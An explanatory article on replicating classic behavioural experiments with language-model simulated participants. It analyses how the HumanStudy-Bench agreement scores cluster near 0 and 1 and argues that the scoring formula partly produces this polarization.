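# All-or-nothing agreement in replications with simulated participants, and what average scores hide

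## How experiments are rerun with simulated participants and scored

A simulated participant is a language model, such as GPT or Claude, prompted to answer one experiment's questions as a single human subject would. Researchers in psychology, economics and neighboring fields create hundreds of simulated participants, run earlier human experiments on them, and check whether they reproduce the human results. An early example is Aher, Arriaga and Kalai's *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022). They called such a simulated study a "Turing Experiment" and used one model to simulate many different subjects by changing the name in the prompt. One of their reruns was the Milgram obedience study, where the outcome is the number of electric shocks a participant administers.

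Simulating participants is cheap. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran 6,588 simulated participants through HumanStudy-Bench, their suite of twelve classic studies, for a total of between 20 cents and about ten dollars, depending on the model and the prompt. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe two ways of using simulated participants. Some researchers check a model against human data in one setting, then use it in place of people in a related setting where no human data exist. Others pilot a study with simulated participants before recruiting people, to catch instructions that participants will misunderstand, get a first indication of the direction of a treatment's effect, or pick the most promising of many designs for a real trial. Stanford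 HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, lists estimating how many subjects a study will need as another use.

### One rerun from start to finish

*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) asked people in a Manhattan park to judge a story about a company chairman. The chairman hears that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The program goes ahead, and the environment suffers. One group of 39 people read this version and said whether he harmed the environment intentionally. Another 39 read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". As Knobe later restated the result, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

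A rerun starts from the published article. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the wording of the materials, the conditions, the statistical tests and the reported numbers, which human reviewers then check. Knobe's original answer sheets aren't needed, because the final comparison uses only the published summary.

The model then receives an instruction that makes it a participant. The simplest version tells the model to follow the experimenter's instructions and answer in the requested format. A fuller version begins with "You are participating in a psychology experiment as a human participant" and may add an age, gender and education, or a full invented biography, such as that of Christopher Hernandez, a landscape architect who plays golf with his brother on Sundays. A simulator is a language model together with its instructions and persona,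 and each specific pairing of a model with a set of instructions and persona is a configuration.

The software then gives the harm story to 39 simulated participants and the help story to another 39, matching Knobe's groups. Each participant answers yes or no and rates the chairman's blame or praise from 0 to 6. The same model produces all 78 sets of answers, so any variety in them must come from differences between the personas and from chance in how the model picks its words. The software then counts the answers, applies the statistical test from the original article, and compares the result with the published one. One complete pass through a study with one configuration is called a run.

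For this study, Liu and colleagues report that the median share of "intentional" answers across configurations was 95.7% for harm and 0% for help. Among Knobe's readers, 82% said the chairman had harmed intentionally and 23% said he had helped intentionally. The simulated asymmetry runs in the same direction as the human one but is much larger, so whether this counts as a successful replication depends on whether one scores the direction of the effect or its size.

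### Four statistical terms

If the choice between "harm" and "help" made no difference to anyone's judgment, two groups of 39 would still differ a little by chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the wording had no effect. For the chairman story, it is about two in ten million. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes there is no effect, p is not the probability that the effect isn't real, though people often misread it that way.

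Effect size is how big a difference is, regardless of how sure anyone can be of it. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. Yes-or-no answers have to be converted to this measure. In Knobe's harm group, 32 readers said yes and 7 said no, compared with 9 and 30 in the help group, so the odds of a yes were about 15 times higher in the harm group. Liu and colleagues take the natural logarithm of that ratio and multiply it by √3/π, which gives d ≈ 1.5. This is very large on the conventional scale, where a small effect starts at 0.2.

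The p-value depends on sample size as well as effect size. With only five readers per group, four yeses in one group and one in the other would be nearly the same gap and give the same d of about 1.5, but an exact test gives a p of about 0.2, which is far from significant. With 10,000 people per group, 52% against 50% gives a highly significant p of about 0.005, but d is only 0.04, a difference few people would care about.

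The Bayes factor compares two suppositions directly. It is the number of times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not:

Bayes factor = P(data | effect) / P(data | no effect)

For a table of counts with two groups and two possible answers, Liu and colleagues approximate the Bayes factor as exp((χ² − ln n)/2), where n is the number of people and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the groups did not differ. The chairman story has χ² = 27.2 and n = 78, so its Bayes factor is roughly 90,000. The two-point gap with 20,000 people is statistically significant, but its Bayes factor is about 0.4, which slightly favors no effect.

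A Bayes factor well below 1 is evidence that there is no effect, which a high p-value can't provide because it may only mean that the sample was small. Liu and colleagues give the example of a test of the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others would choose as they do. The human data have a Bayes factor of around 100 million. A hypothetical simulator that fails to show the effect gets 0.15, meaning its data are almost seven times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one. HumanStudy-Bench's main agreement score, the Probability Alignment Score (PAS), is based on such Bayes factors. It runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that human and simulated data support the same conclusion on a test. A separate score, the Effect Consistency Score (ECS), runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the simulated effect sizes match the human ones.

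### From single answers to a benchmark average

Researchers score agreement at several levels, and a high score at one level doesn't guarantee a high score at the next. The lowest level is the single answer. Hullman and colleagues cite a project that built simulations of 1,000 people from long interviews with them. The simulations reproduced those people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. Finding an effect requires comparing answers, so the next level is the test, which is one statistical comparison. For example, one test compares how often readers answered "intentional" to the harm story and to the help story. Knobe ran another test of the same idea with 21 readers per group, using a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers instead of the chairman. In that test, 77% answered "intentional" to the harm story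 and 30% to the help story.

A study may contain several hypotheses, and each hypothesis may rest on several tests. Knobe's study, for instance, includes the hypothesis that people call harmful side effects intentional more readily than helpful ones, but he also asked about blame and praise. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses*, Liu and colleagues average the tests within each hypothesis, then the hypotheses within each study, then the twelve studies, which gives one score for all 45 hypotheses. A study with many tests therefore counts no more than a study with few.

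The test is the most important level of comparison for all-or-nothing agreement, because researchers use it to decide whether there is an effect. Matching test results is also a stricter standard than general resemblance. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that researchers often find simulated effects in the same direction as human ones, but that it remains uncertain whether applying the same statistical model to both sets of data leads to the same inference.

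### Simulating, forecasting and reanalyzing

Simulating participants is different from asking a model to forecast an experiment's result. A forecasting model reads a description of the whole design, with all its conditions, and estimates the result without playing a participant. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested this on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the effect sizes later found, close to the 0.87 for 119 human experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was 0.07.

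Liu and colleagues argue that forecasting cannot replace simulation, because many findings (a difference between subgroups, the course of a game over several rounds) exist only in the combined behavior of many individuals. GPT-4's 0.89 suggests that a direct forecast can still rank effects by size very well. But a model can do well at one task and poorly at the other. In *Automated Social Science*, as summarized by The Living Library, Manning, Zhu and Horton simulated an auction and got results close to what auction theory predicts, while the same model gave inaccurate final prices when asked for them directly. Conversely, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2 could identify a well-known trust experiment, in which one player sends money and another decides how much to return, in 95% of runs, but its simulated participants scored 0.29 on that study.

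An AI agent can also reanalyze real human data by writing code to analyze the original dataset and checking whether the published figures reappear. This involves no simulated participants, so a failure points to a problem in the paper, the data or the agent's code, and doesn't show whether models behave like human subjects. Replication in the older sense involves collecting new evidence from people, and it often fails as well. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers examined findings from 164 published studies and could replicate about half. A published result may therefore be wrong about people, and a simulator whose results differ from a shaky finding may not be wrong.

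### Two simulators with the same average

Anyone who uses simulation to decide what to test on people can make two kinds of error. A false positive sends money and volunteers to a trial of an effect that doesn't exist. This error seems to be common. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 experiments with three models, and where the original study had found nothing significant, the models produced a significant result 68% to 83% of the time. Simulated data are less noisy, which they say may be part of the reason. A false positive is discovered when the human trial fails, but a false negative may never be discovered, because a treatment that would have worked is dropped from the shortlist and nobody runs the trial.

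In an invented example, two simulators are scored from 0 to 1 on ten tests, each of an effect that is firmly established in people. Simulator A gets 0.97 on five tests and 0.03 on the other five. Simulator B gets 0.50 on all ten. Both average 0.50, so they would tie in a ranking by average score.

A researcher who knows which five tests A does well on can use it for similar experiments. If the scores are probabilities and the tests are independent, A has a 0.97⁵, or about 86%, chance of matching the human conclusion on all five, compared with 3% for B on any five tests. A's failures are also worth studying, because the five missed effects may all involve money, or several rounds of play, in which case the researcher could avoid using A for experiments like those. But the researcher can't get the human result by reversing A's bad answers. If A shows no effect where its score is 0.03, people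 do show one, but it could run in either direction.

None of B's tests is reliable, and they don't differ in a way that would show where B works. When the human effect is certain, a score of 0.50 usually means that the simulated data are inconclusive, with a Bayes factor near 1. B's one advantage is that a researcher can see this without human data.

The researcher gets no such warning from A. Suppose they simulate an eleventh experiment that nobody has run on people, and they don't know which five of the earlier tests it resembles. A will probably return a clear result, but there is about a one in two chance that people would behave differently.

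## Scores near 0 and 1 in a benchmark of twelve classic studies

Real simulators in HumanStudy-Bench resemble simulator A more than simulator B. More than half of their scores on single tests are below 0.1 or above 0.9, while their overall averages all fall between 0.36 and 0.59.

### Twelve studies, ten models and four descriptions

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) narrowed about 100 candidate studies to twelve, as they describe in *Validated Hypotheses as a Lens for Human-Likeness Evaluation in AI Agents*, an early draft of their paper. They required full documentation of the materials, measurable outcomes with clearly specified statistical tests, and a procedure that works in text, which excluded studies involving brain scans or other special equipment. They also required that later research on people support the findings.

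| Study | Domain | What the simulated participant does | Scored hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus (1977) | Cognition | Chooses an action, such as whether to wear an advertising sign around campus, and estimates how many peers would choose the same | 5 |
| Anchoring (1995) | Cognition | Says whether a quantity is above or below a given number, then estimates it | 4 |
| Framing (1981) | Cognition | Chooses between options worded as gains or as losses | 4 |
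| Representativeness (1972) | Cognition | Judges how likely certain samples are, such as a particular order of boys and girls in a family | 6 |
| Beauty contest (1995) | Strategic interaction | Guesses a number from 0 to 100, aiming for a fixed multiple of the group's average guess, over four rounds | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem (1992) | Strategic interaction | Cooperates or competes, with the opponent's move known or unknown | 1 |
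| Bargaining (1994) | Strategic interaction | Proposes how to split $5 or $10 with a partner, who in some versions can refuse | 2 |
| Trust game (1995) | Strategic interaction | Sends part of $10 to a partner, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return | 4 |
| Side effects (2003) | Social psychology | Judges whether a harmful or helpful side effect was intentional | 4 |
| Impression formation (1946) | Social psychology | Reads a list of traits, such as "intelligent" and "warm", and judges the person | 5 |
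| Minimal groups (1996) | Social psychology | Divides points between members of two groups formed by a coin toss | 1 |
| Pluralistic ignorance (1993) | Social psychology | Rates their own comfort with campus drinking and that of the average student | 3 |

The 45 hypotheses in the last column don't count equally in the final average. The one about minimal groups has as much weight as all six about the beauty contest combined. The human evidence for the hypotheses is also uneven. For 21 of them, Liu and colleagues found a later experiment or meta-analysis that tested the same or a very similar comparison and got a result in the same direction. For the other 24, later research supports the broader effect but did not test the specific comparison, so a low score on one of these could occasionally mean that the original study was wrong about people. The team left out hypotheses for which the later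 evidence was mixed, contrary or missing.

The ten models are Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Nemo, Gemma 4 26b, GPT-5 Nano, GPT OSS 120b, GPT OSS 20b, Qwen3 Next 80b and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model ran with four descriptions of the participant: blank, role-play (only the instruction to answer as a human participant), demographic and backstory. The resulting 40 configurations had 6,588 simulated participants each, or about 264,000 in total.

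### From "bimodal" to "polarized"

The first HumanStudy-Bench paper, from early 2026, plotted the scores of all the tests together and described "a distinct bimodality" in the simulators' scores, whereas human scores had a single peak. It attributed the pattern to "intrinsic model features". A revision of that paper said simulators either closely replicated an effect or missed it almost entirely, "with little intermediate mass". The early draft of the later paper used the word "bimodally", but in the current version Liu and colleagues instead write that agreement is "often polarized", with 25% of test-level scores above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1.

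The other 44% of scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. An even spread from 0 to 1 would put 80% of scores in that range and 10% in each of the outer tenths. The top tenth therefore has two and a half times as many scores as it would under an even spread, and the bottom tenth has about three times as many. The eight tenths in the middle hold an average of 5.5% each. Scores cluster near 0 and 1, but almost half are in the middle, so "little intermediate mass" is too strong, and the milder wording of the current version fits the numbers better.

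The contrast with people is less informative because the team chose studies whose effects hold up. New human data should therefore agree with the published results on most tests, giving a single peak near 1. The current version includes a more useful human comparison. Liu and colleagues treated each published effect as the true one and used random numbers, with no language model, to generate 1,000 repetitions of each test at the original sample size. These randomly generated replications had an average PAS of 0.848, which is below 1 because some of the published results are not strongly significant. A simulator that behaved exactly like the original participants should therefore score about 0.85. The best of the 40 configurations, GPT-5 Nano with a backstory, scored 0.589.

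These texts describe successive rounds of largely the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm one another. Between rounds, the team replaced one of the ten models, Mistral Small Creative, with Gemma 4, swapped one minimal-groups study for another, and changed how it averages scores. The pattern held despite these changes, which is mildly reassuring, but a separate team finding it again with different studies would be much stronger evidence.

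### How to test for two peaks

Looking at a plot is a poor way to count peaks, because the number you see depends on how much the plotting software smooths the data. Liu and colleagues don't report using any of the formal statistical methods for counting peaks, but their two percentages allow a rough check.

The best known is Hartigan's dip test. It uses the cumulative curve F(x), which gives the share of scores at or below each value x. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip measures how far the observed curve is from the nearest curve G with that shape:

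dip = min over single-peaked G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

A researcher then works out how often an evenly spread sample of the same size would have a dip at least this large. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, the researcher rejects the idea that the distribution has a single peak.

For HumanStudy-Bench, the cumulative curve reaches 31% at a score of 0.1, 75% at 0.9, and 100% at 1. If the distribution had a single peak at or below 0.1, the curve could not get steeper after that peak. A curve that passed through 31% at 0.1 and 100% at 1 would then have to lie on or above the straight line between those points, which reaches 92% at 0.9. The observed curve is 17 percentage points lower. Even the best single-peaked curve is off by half of this difference, so the dip is at least 0.087. A peak near 1 fits worse, with a dip of at least 0.113, and a peak in the middle doesn't improve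 the fit either.

In evenly spread samples of 100 scores, the dip exceeds about 0.05 only one time in twenty, and this threshold falls as samples get larger. Forty configurations and at least 45 tests give roughly 1,800 scores or more. If these were independent, a dip of 0.087 would easily rule out a single peak, but they all come from the same ten models and twelve studies. With 50 independent scores, the threshold would be about 0.07, which 0.087 still exceeds. With only twelve, one for each study, it would be above 0.1, and the test would be inconclusive. A dip test would therefore probably have supported the description "bimodal", but not when counting only one score per study. Even a clear result would show only that there is more than one peak, and there could be a third in the middle.

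Another method is to fit mixture models. A researcher fits one simple distribution to the data, then a blend of two, and checks whether the blend fits enough better to justify its extra parameters. But the number of distributions in the best blend can differ from the number of peaks. Two equally large bell curves with the same spread merge into a single peak unless their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. A single distribution can also have two peaks. Scores that run from 0 to 1 are usually modeled with a beta distribution, which can be U-shaped, with a peak at each end. Scores can therefore be polarized even when one beta distribution fits them best.

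The bimodality coefficient is the easiest to calculate:

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its variation comes from values far from the average. An evenly spread distribution has a bimodality coefficient of 0.556, and researchers often take a higher value as a sign of two peaks. The HumanStudy-Bench distribution has a coefficient of 0.73 if the scores are spread evenly within each of the three bands.

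That number isn't convincing by itself, because a lopsided distribution with one peak can have an even higher coefficient. For example, a hypothetical simulator that fails almost everything might have 90% of its scores spread evenly below 0.1 and the other 10% spread evenly over the rest of the scale. This distribution has only one peak, at the bottom, but its coefficient is 0.89. The problem matters most for single configurations and single domains, where simulators may miss most of the effects. It is smaller for the pooled scores because they are fairly symmetrical.

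### Are the tests simply easy or hard?

All 40 published averages are between 0.359 and 0.589, so no configuration does well on every study. This rules out the possibility that the pooled scores have two peaks because half of the configurations are excellent and half are useless. Such a mix would produce peaks near 1 and 0 even if each configuration were consistent, but the excellent configurations would have averages near 0.85 and the useless ones much closer to 0.

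The other possibility is that the tests differ in difficulty, with some so easy that every simulator passes and the rest so hard that every simulator fails. The revision of the first paper rejects this explanation because the tests' average scores, each taken over all configurations, cover a broad range. An invented example with four simulators and five tests shows how these averages can be spread out even when the scores behind them cluster near 0 and 1.

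| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Simulator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator C | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Simulator D | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Simulator E | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulator F | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Test's average | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.97 | |

Every score in this table is near 0 or 1, but the tests' averages are spread evenly from 0.03 to 0.97. When scores are this polarized, a test's average is roughly the share of simulators that reproduce the effect, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If each test were simply easy or hard for all simulators, every average would be near 0 or 1, as it is for tests 1 and 5. The broad range of averages in HumanStudy-Bench therefore rules out test difficulty alone as the explanation for the polarized scores.

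The revision's second argument is that configurations differ most on tests of medium difficulty. This is partly arithmetic. If scores between 0 and 1 have an average of m, their variance can't exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.25 when the average is 0.5 but less than 0.05 when it is 0.05. Variation therefore has to shrink as the average approaches 0 or 1, whatever the simulators do. But it didn't have to be large in the middle, because every configuration could have scored about 0.5 on the medium tests. The large variation there means that a middling average usually hides disagreement, as in test 3.

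The revision goes further and says that architectural choices decide whether a simulator succeeds on these tests. The data don't support that. Two configurations can disagree because they use different models or participant descriptions, or simply by chance. In the current version, Liu and colleagues say only that the configurations disagree, "without attributing the variation to a particular architectural mechanism". Disagreement alone also can't explain the polarization. It explains why a test has both high and low scores, but not why so few scores fall in between, which could be partly due to the scoring formula.

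Differences between the tests still matter a lot. Knobe's story about the chairman is close to the easy extreme, and some tasks in the framing study are close to the hard one. In the study's best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One group chooses between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other group gets the same options worded as deaths: 400 die for certain, or there is a two-in-three chance that everyone dies. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72% chose the certain option when it was worded as lives saved, and 22% when it was worded as deaths. Liu and colleagues found that most configurations favored the certain option under both wordings.

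Scores also differ between domains. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the role-play instruction gets a PAS of 0.62 in social psychology and 0.26 in strategic interaction. Its overall average of 0.43 implies about 0.42 in cognition but doesn't describe its performance well in either of the other two domains. Across all configurations, social psychology scores 0.18 higher than strategic interaction and 0.03 higher than cognition. Four studies per domain are too few to conclude that models understand judgments about people better than games about money. The domains also differ in the types of effect they contain and in how many rounds the tasks last, and Liu and colleagues treat the comparison as purely descriptive.

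The highest-scoring configuration differs by domain. Gemini 3 Flash with a backstory leads in cognition, GPT-5 Nano with demographics in strategic interaction, and GPT OSS 120b with a backstory in social psychology. The social psychology result would be hard to guess from the overall ranking, where GPT OSS 120b is only slightly above the middle with a backstory and last of all 40 configurations with a blank description. Someone planning a social psychology pilot would do better to choose a configuration by its score in that domain than by its overall average.

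### Missing effects and effects of the wrong size

A low PAS can mean that the simulated data show no effect or that they show the opposite one. Liu and colleagues took every combination of a test and a configuration where the human data favor an effect in a particular direction, and checked whether the simulated data favor the same direction, the opposite direction or no effect. In 50% of cases, the simulated data favor no effect or the opposite one. This figure combines the two outcomes, which hides a practical difference, since a reversed effect might lead a researcher to recommend a harmful treatment rather than just drop a useful one.

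The 50% is also much higher than the 31% of scores below 0.1. The two figures don't have exactly the same base, but the gap suggests that in many mismatches the simulated data may lean only slightly toward "no effect", which gives a score in the middle of the scale. Some of the 44% of scores in the middle are therefore mismatches too, and a researcher who looked only at the lower peak would undercount them. The p-values show a similar pattern. Nearly all of them are close to 0 for the human studies, but for simulators with backstories they vary widely and a substantial share are above 0.05.

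Simulated effects in the right direction are often the wrong size. Liu and colleagues compared sizes only where the human effect had a Cohen's d of at least 0.2, because a ratio to a number near zero means little. In that comparison, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. If the 50% rate for the right direction and the 46% rate for roughly the right size applied to the same set of results, about 23% of the simulated results would have both (0.50 × 0.46).

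In the study of campus drinking, for example, the simulated effect was too small. Students rated the average student as 1.71 points more comfortable with drinking than themselves. The median gap among simulated participants was 0.63 points, which is in the right direction but only 37% of the human gap, so it counts as a mismatch in size.

The team chose a factor of two because, in large projects that repeated published experiments with new human participants, the new effects were on average around half as large as the original ones. A simulated effect that is smaller than the published one could therefore be closer to the true effect in people. This can excuse only a minority of the mismatches, however, because simulators exaggerated effects more often than they understated them.

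The ECS results show that researchers can't correct exaggerated effects by scaling them all down by the same factor, because the exaggeration isn't consistent. The best configuration on ECS, GPT-5 Nano with the role-play instruction, scores 0.292, compared with 0.972 for the imaginary human replications. Its effects are close to the human ones in average size and spread, but the correlation between the two is only about 0.30. It understates some effects and overstates others, and the tests on which it shows large effects are often not the ones on which people do.

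Liu and colleagues also checked whether the low ECS comes from converting different kinds of statistics to one common scale. They recalculated the ECS separately for each major type of test and got averages between 0.06 and 0.22, so the conversion is not the main cause.

### Old studies and small models

The twelve original studies date from 1946 to 2003. Most of their participants were university students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands, and the only sample from outside a university was Knobe's, in a Manhattan park. Some of the later research supporting the hypotheses comes from other regions, including a replication in 19 countries, but most of it also comes from Western, educated populations. A score near 1 means agreement with a result from these groups, so a simulator could score well and still be wrong about older people, people in other countries,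 or students today.

Some tasks also change when converted to text. Many participants in the bargaining study divided real money, but a simulated participant has none to lose. A low score in strategic interaction could reflect that difference as much as a failure to imitate human reasoning.

Because the suite consists of well-supported effects, nearly all of which people do show, the benchmark mainly measures whether simulators miss real effects. It can't measure how often they produce effects that people don't show, which was the more common problem in the 156 experiments that Cui, Li and Zhou reran. A simulator that always produced a significant effect in the expected direction would score very well on HumanStudy-Bench but would be useless for deciding which treatments to test.

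The choice of models is the other major limit. Most of the ten are small or inexpensive models from 2025 and early 2026, and Mistral Nemo dates from 2024. The first paper reported that expensive "flagship" models did no better than the others, but the proprietary models in the current suite (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast) are their makers' smaller or faster versions. The current paper more accurately describes the comparison as one between proprietary and open-weight models, and reports an average difference of 0.012, which is not statistically significant. The two GPT OSS models allow a more direct comparison of size. Averaged over the four descriptions, the 120-billion-parameter version scores 0.41 and the 20-billion-parameter version scores 0.44.

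In another benchmark, SimBench, Hu, Baumann and colleagues combine 20 datasets on tasks from moral decisions to economic choices. They find that simulations improve as models get larger, though overall performance remains limited. SimBench's participants come from many countries, and its tasks are much more varied than those in the twelve classic experiments. Because the two benchmarks give different results on model size, it is risky to extend the HumanStudy-Bench averages to today's strongest models. The distribution of those models' scores is even harder to predict, because a better simulator could turn many of the scores near 0 into scores near 1 and leave as few in between as before.

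## How the scoring formula pushes results toward 0 and 1

PAS converts the strength of statistical evidence into a probability in a way that pushes most results toward 0 or 1. In a test with 150 simulated participants per group, raising the simulated effect from 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations can raise the score from 0.21 to 0.96, while raising it from 0.5 to 5 barely changes the score. Scores can therefore cluster near 0 and 1 even when the simulated effects don't fall into two distinct groups.

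### From a Bayes factor to a score

Turning a Bayes factor (BF) into the probability that an effect exists requires a starting probability, and Liu and colleagues start every test at 50%. Bayes' rule then gives

probability of an effect = BF / (1 + BF)

A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the probability at 0.5, a factor of 9 raises it to 0.9, and a factor of 1/9 lowers it to 0.1. The benchmark's software does this once for the human data, which gives a probability h, and once for the simulated data, which gives s. In its simplest form, with two possible states (effect or no effect), PAS is the probability that both populations are in the same state:

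PAS = h × s + (1 − h) × (1 − s)

Multiplying h by s assumes that the remaining uncertainty about people is independent of the remaining uncertainty about the simulator. In a revision of their first paper, Liu and colleagues justified this by saying that the simulator had not trained on the original participants' responses. The current version only states it as an assumption, which is safer. Someone who thinks that models absorb human biases from text would expect an effect to be present in both populations or absent from both, and the formula cannot represent that belief.

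The assumption matters little when the human evidence is overwhelming, as it is for many of these classic effects. The formula can be rearranged as

PAS = (1 − h) + (2h − 1) × s

If h is 1, the right-hand side equals s, the simulator's own probability of an effect. For Knobe's chairman story, the Bayes factor is about 90,000 and h is 0.99999, so the score is almost exactly s. The score then depends on the human data only for the conclusion that there is an effect, and not for the size of that effect.

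An early draft of the current paper gives the wrong PAS in its worked example. For the false consensus effect, Liu and colleagues give h as about 1.0 and a hypothetical simulator's s as about 0.13, then report a PAS of about 0.20. The stated formula gives 1.0 × 0.13 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.13. Fixed code computes the benchmark's real scores, so the error probably affects only the example.

Weaker human evidence narrows the range of possible scores. Knobe's second test, with the lieutenant and his soldiers, had 42 readers and a χ² of 9.5, which gives a Bayes factor of about 18 and an h of about 0.95. No simulator can score above 0.95 or below 0.05 on that test, and one that returned exactly Knobe's counts would score only 0.90. If h is 0.5, the two-state formula gives every simulator 0.5, whatever its participants answered. Liu and colleagues intend this because they don't want to penalize a simulator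 for failing to reproduce noise.

Doubtful human evidence therefore keeps scores away from 0 and 1. A score can reach the top or bottom tenth of the scale only if h is above 0.9 or below 0.1. Some of the 44% of HumanStudy-Bench scores in the middle may come from tests where the human result was not decisive, which would make them weak evidence about the simulators.

### Effects in the wrong direction

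The two-state formula has an obvious flaw. If people prefer the certain option when a choice is worded as a gain, and simulated participants strongly prefer it when the choice is worded as a loss, both datasets contain an effect and the score is close to 1. The benchmark therefore uses three states wherever a test has a direction: a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect. The software splits the probability of an effect between the two directions, according to how clearly the data lean one way, and adds up the three ways of agreeing:

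PAS = h₊s₊ + h₋s₋ + h₀s₀

With a certain positive effect in people, this reduces to s₊, the simulator's probability of a positive effect. A strongly reversed effect now scores close to 0. So does a simulator that shows no difference at all, because its small remaining probability of an effect is divided equally between the two directions. (In the false consensus example, the three-state score would be about 0.11, which isn't the printed 0.20 either.)

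Some tests, such as a comparison of three or more groups at once, have no single direction. For these, the software uses the two-state formula instead, so a simulator could put the groups in the wrong order and still score near 1.

The three-state form also changes how ambiguous human evidence affects scores. An h of 0.5 usually comes from data that lean clearly one way but not strongly enough to rule out chance. A simulator that shows the same effect, or no effect, then scores about 0.5, while one that shows a reversed effect scores close to 0. All simulators get the same score, one third, only if the human probabilities are equal across the three states.

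### How narrow the middle of the scale is

Published summary statistics are enough to see how quickly the score moves from one end to the other. Faulkenberry (2017), in *Approximating Bayes factors from minimal ANOVA summaries*, derived an approximate Bayes factor that needs only the reported F statistic, its degrees of freedom and the number of observations. *The Pearson Bayes factor* (2020) notes that the formula carries over to a comparison of two groups, because F is then the square of the t statistic. In that case

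BF = exp((n/2) × ln(1 + t²/df)) / √n

Here n is the total number of participants, df is n − 2, and t is the difference between the two group averages divided by its standard error. The exponential makes the Bayes factor rise steeply as t grows. Dividing by √n penalizes the hypothesis that an effect exists, because that hypothesis has one more adjustable parameter than the hypothesis of no effect.

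For two groups of 150, the score lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only when t is between about 1.1 and 3.2, or Cohen's d is between about 0.13 and 0.37. The table gives the score for several simulated effects and three sample sizes, using the two-state formula and assuming the human effect is certain.

| Simulated effect (d) | 20 per group | 150 per group | 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
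| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Since t is measured in standard errors, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about two standard errors. PAS is therefore close to a yes-or-no verdict, with a gradual transition roughly as wide as the sampling error. Liu and colleagues wanted a gradual transition because comparing significance decisions directly treats results with p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 as opposites. With two groups of 150, those two results would score 0.29 and 0.28.

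The window moves toward smaller effects and narrows as samples grow. With 1,000 participants per group, it runs from a d of about 0.08 to 0.16. With 20 per group, a score of 0.9 requires a d of about 0.92, and under this formula no score can fall below 0.14, because so few participants can't provide strong evidence that an effect is absent. HumanStudy-Bench matches the simulated sample to the original one, so the same simulated effect of 0.2 can score 0.16, 0.21 or 1.00 depending only on how many people the original researchers recruited.

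### One peak of effects, two peaks of scores

The revision of the first paper contains a formula that makes the consequence easy to state. Liu and colleagues write the probability of an effect as an S-shaped function of L, the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

They use the S-shape to argue that PAS is steadier than a yes-or-no verdict near the boundary, but it also determines how scores spread out across many tests. If L follows a bell curve centered on 0, the scores have one peak when the standard deviation of L is at most √2 (about 1.41) and two peaks when it is larger. A standard deviation of 1.41 means that Bayes factors typically vary by a factor of about four in either direction, which is very little. With two groups of 150, going from no effect to a d of 0.5 multiplies the Bayes factor by more than 9,000.

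The same thing happens with effect sizes. Suppose every test has two groups of 150, every human effect is certain and positive, and the simulated effects follow a bell curve with an average d of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Under the three-state formula, about 31% of the scores fall below 0.1, about 25% fall above 0.9, and the other 44% lie between. These shares match those in HumanStudy-Bench. The most common simulated effect, 0.24, gets a score of about 0.33, in the middle of the scale, where scores are sparse.

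The match is not evidence that the real effects are distributed this way, because a bell curve has two adjustable numbers, which can always be tuned to reproduce two percentages. But the example shows that the published percentages alone can't establish that the simulator has two distinct kinds of behavior, catching an effect or missing it. A simulator whose effects vary smoothly around a modest average could produce the same percentages.

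Liu and colleagues' earlier check on test difficulty doesn't address this effect. They measured difficulty by average PAS, so the formula had already affected every number they compared.

### The benchmark's own prior

In HumanStudy-Bench, Liu and colleagues use a formula like the approximation behind the table only for tables of counts. For t tests and analyses of variance, which make up most of the tests, they use the JZS prior, a standard assumption about which effect sizes are plausible before anyone has seen the data. For t tests, this prior puts half of its probability on effect sizes between −0.71 and 0.71.

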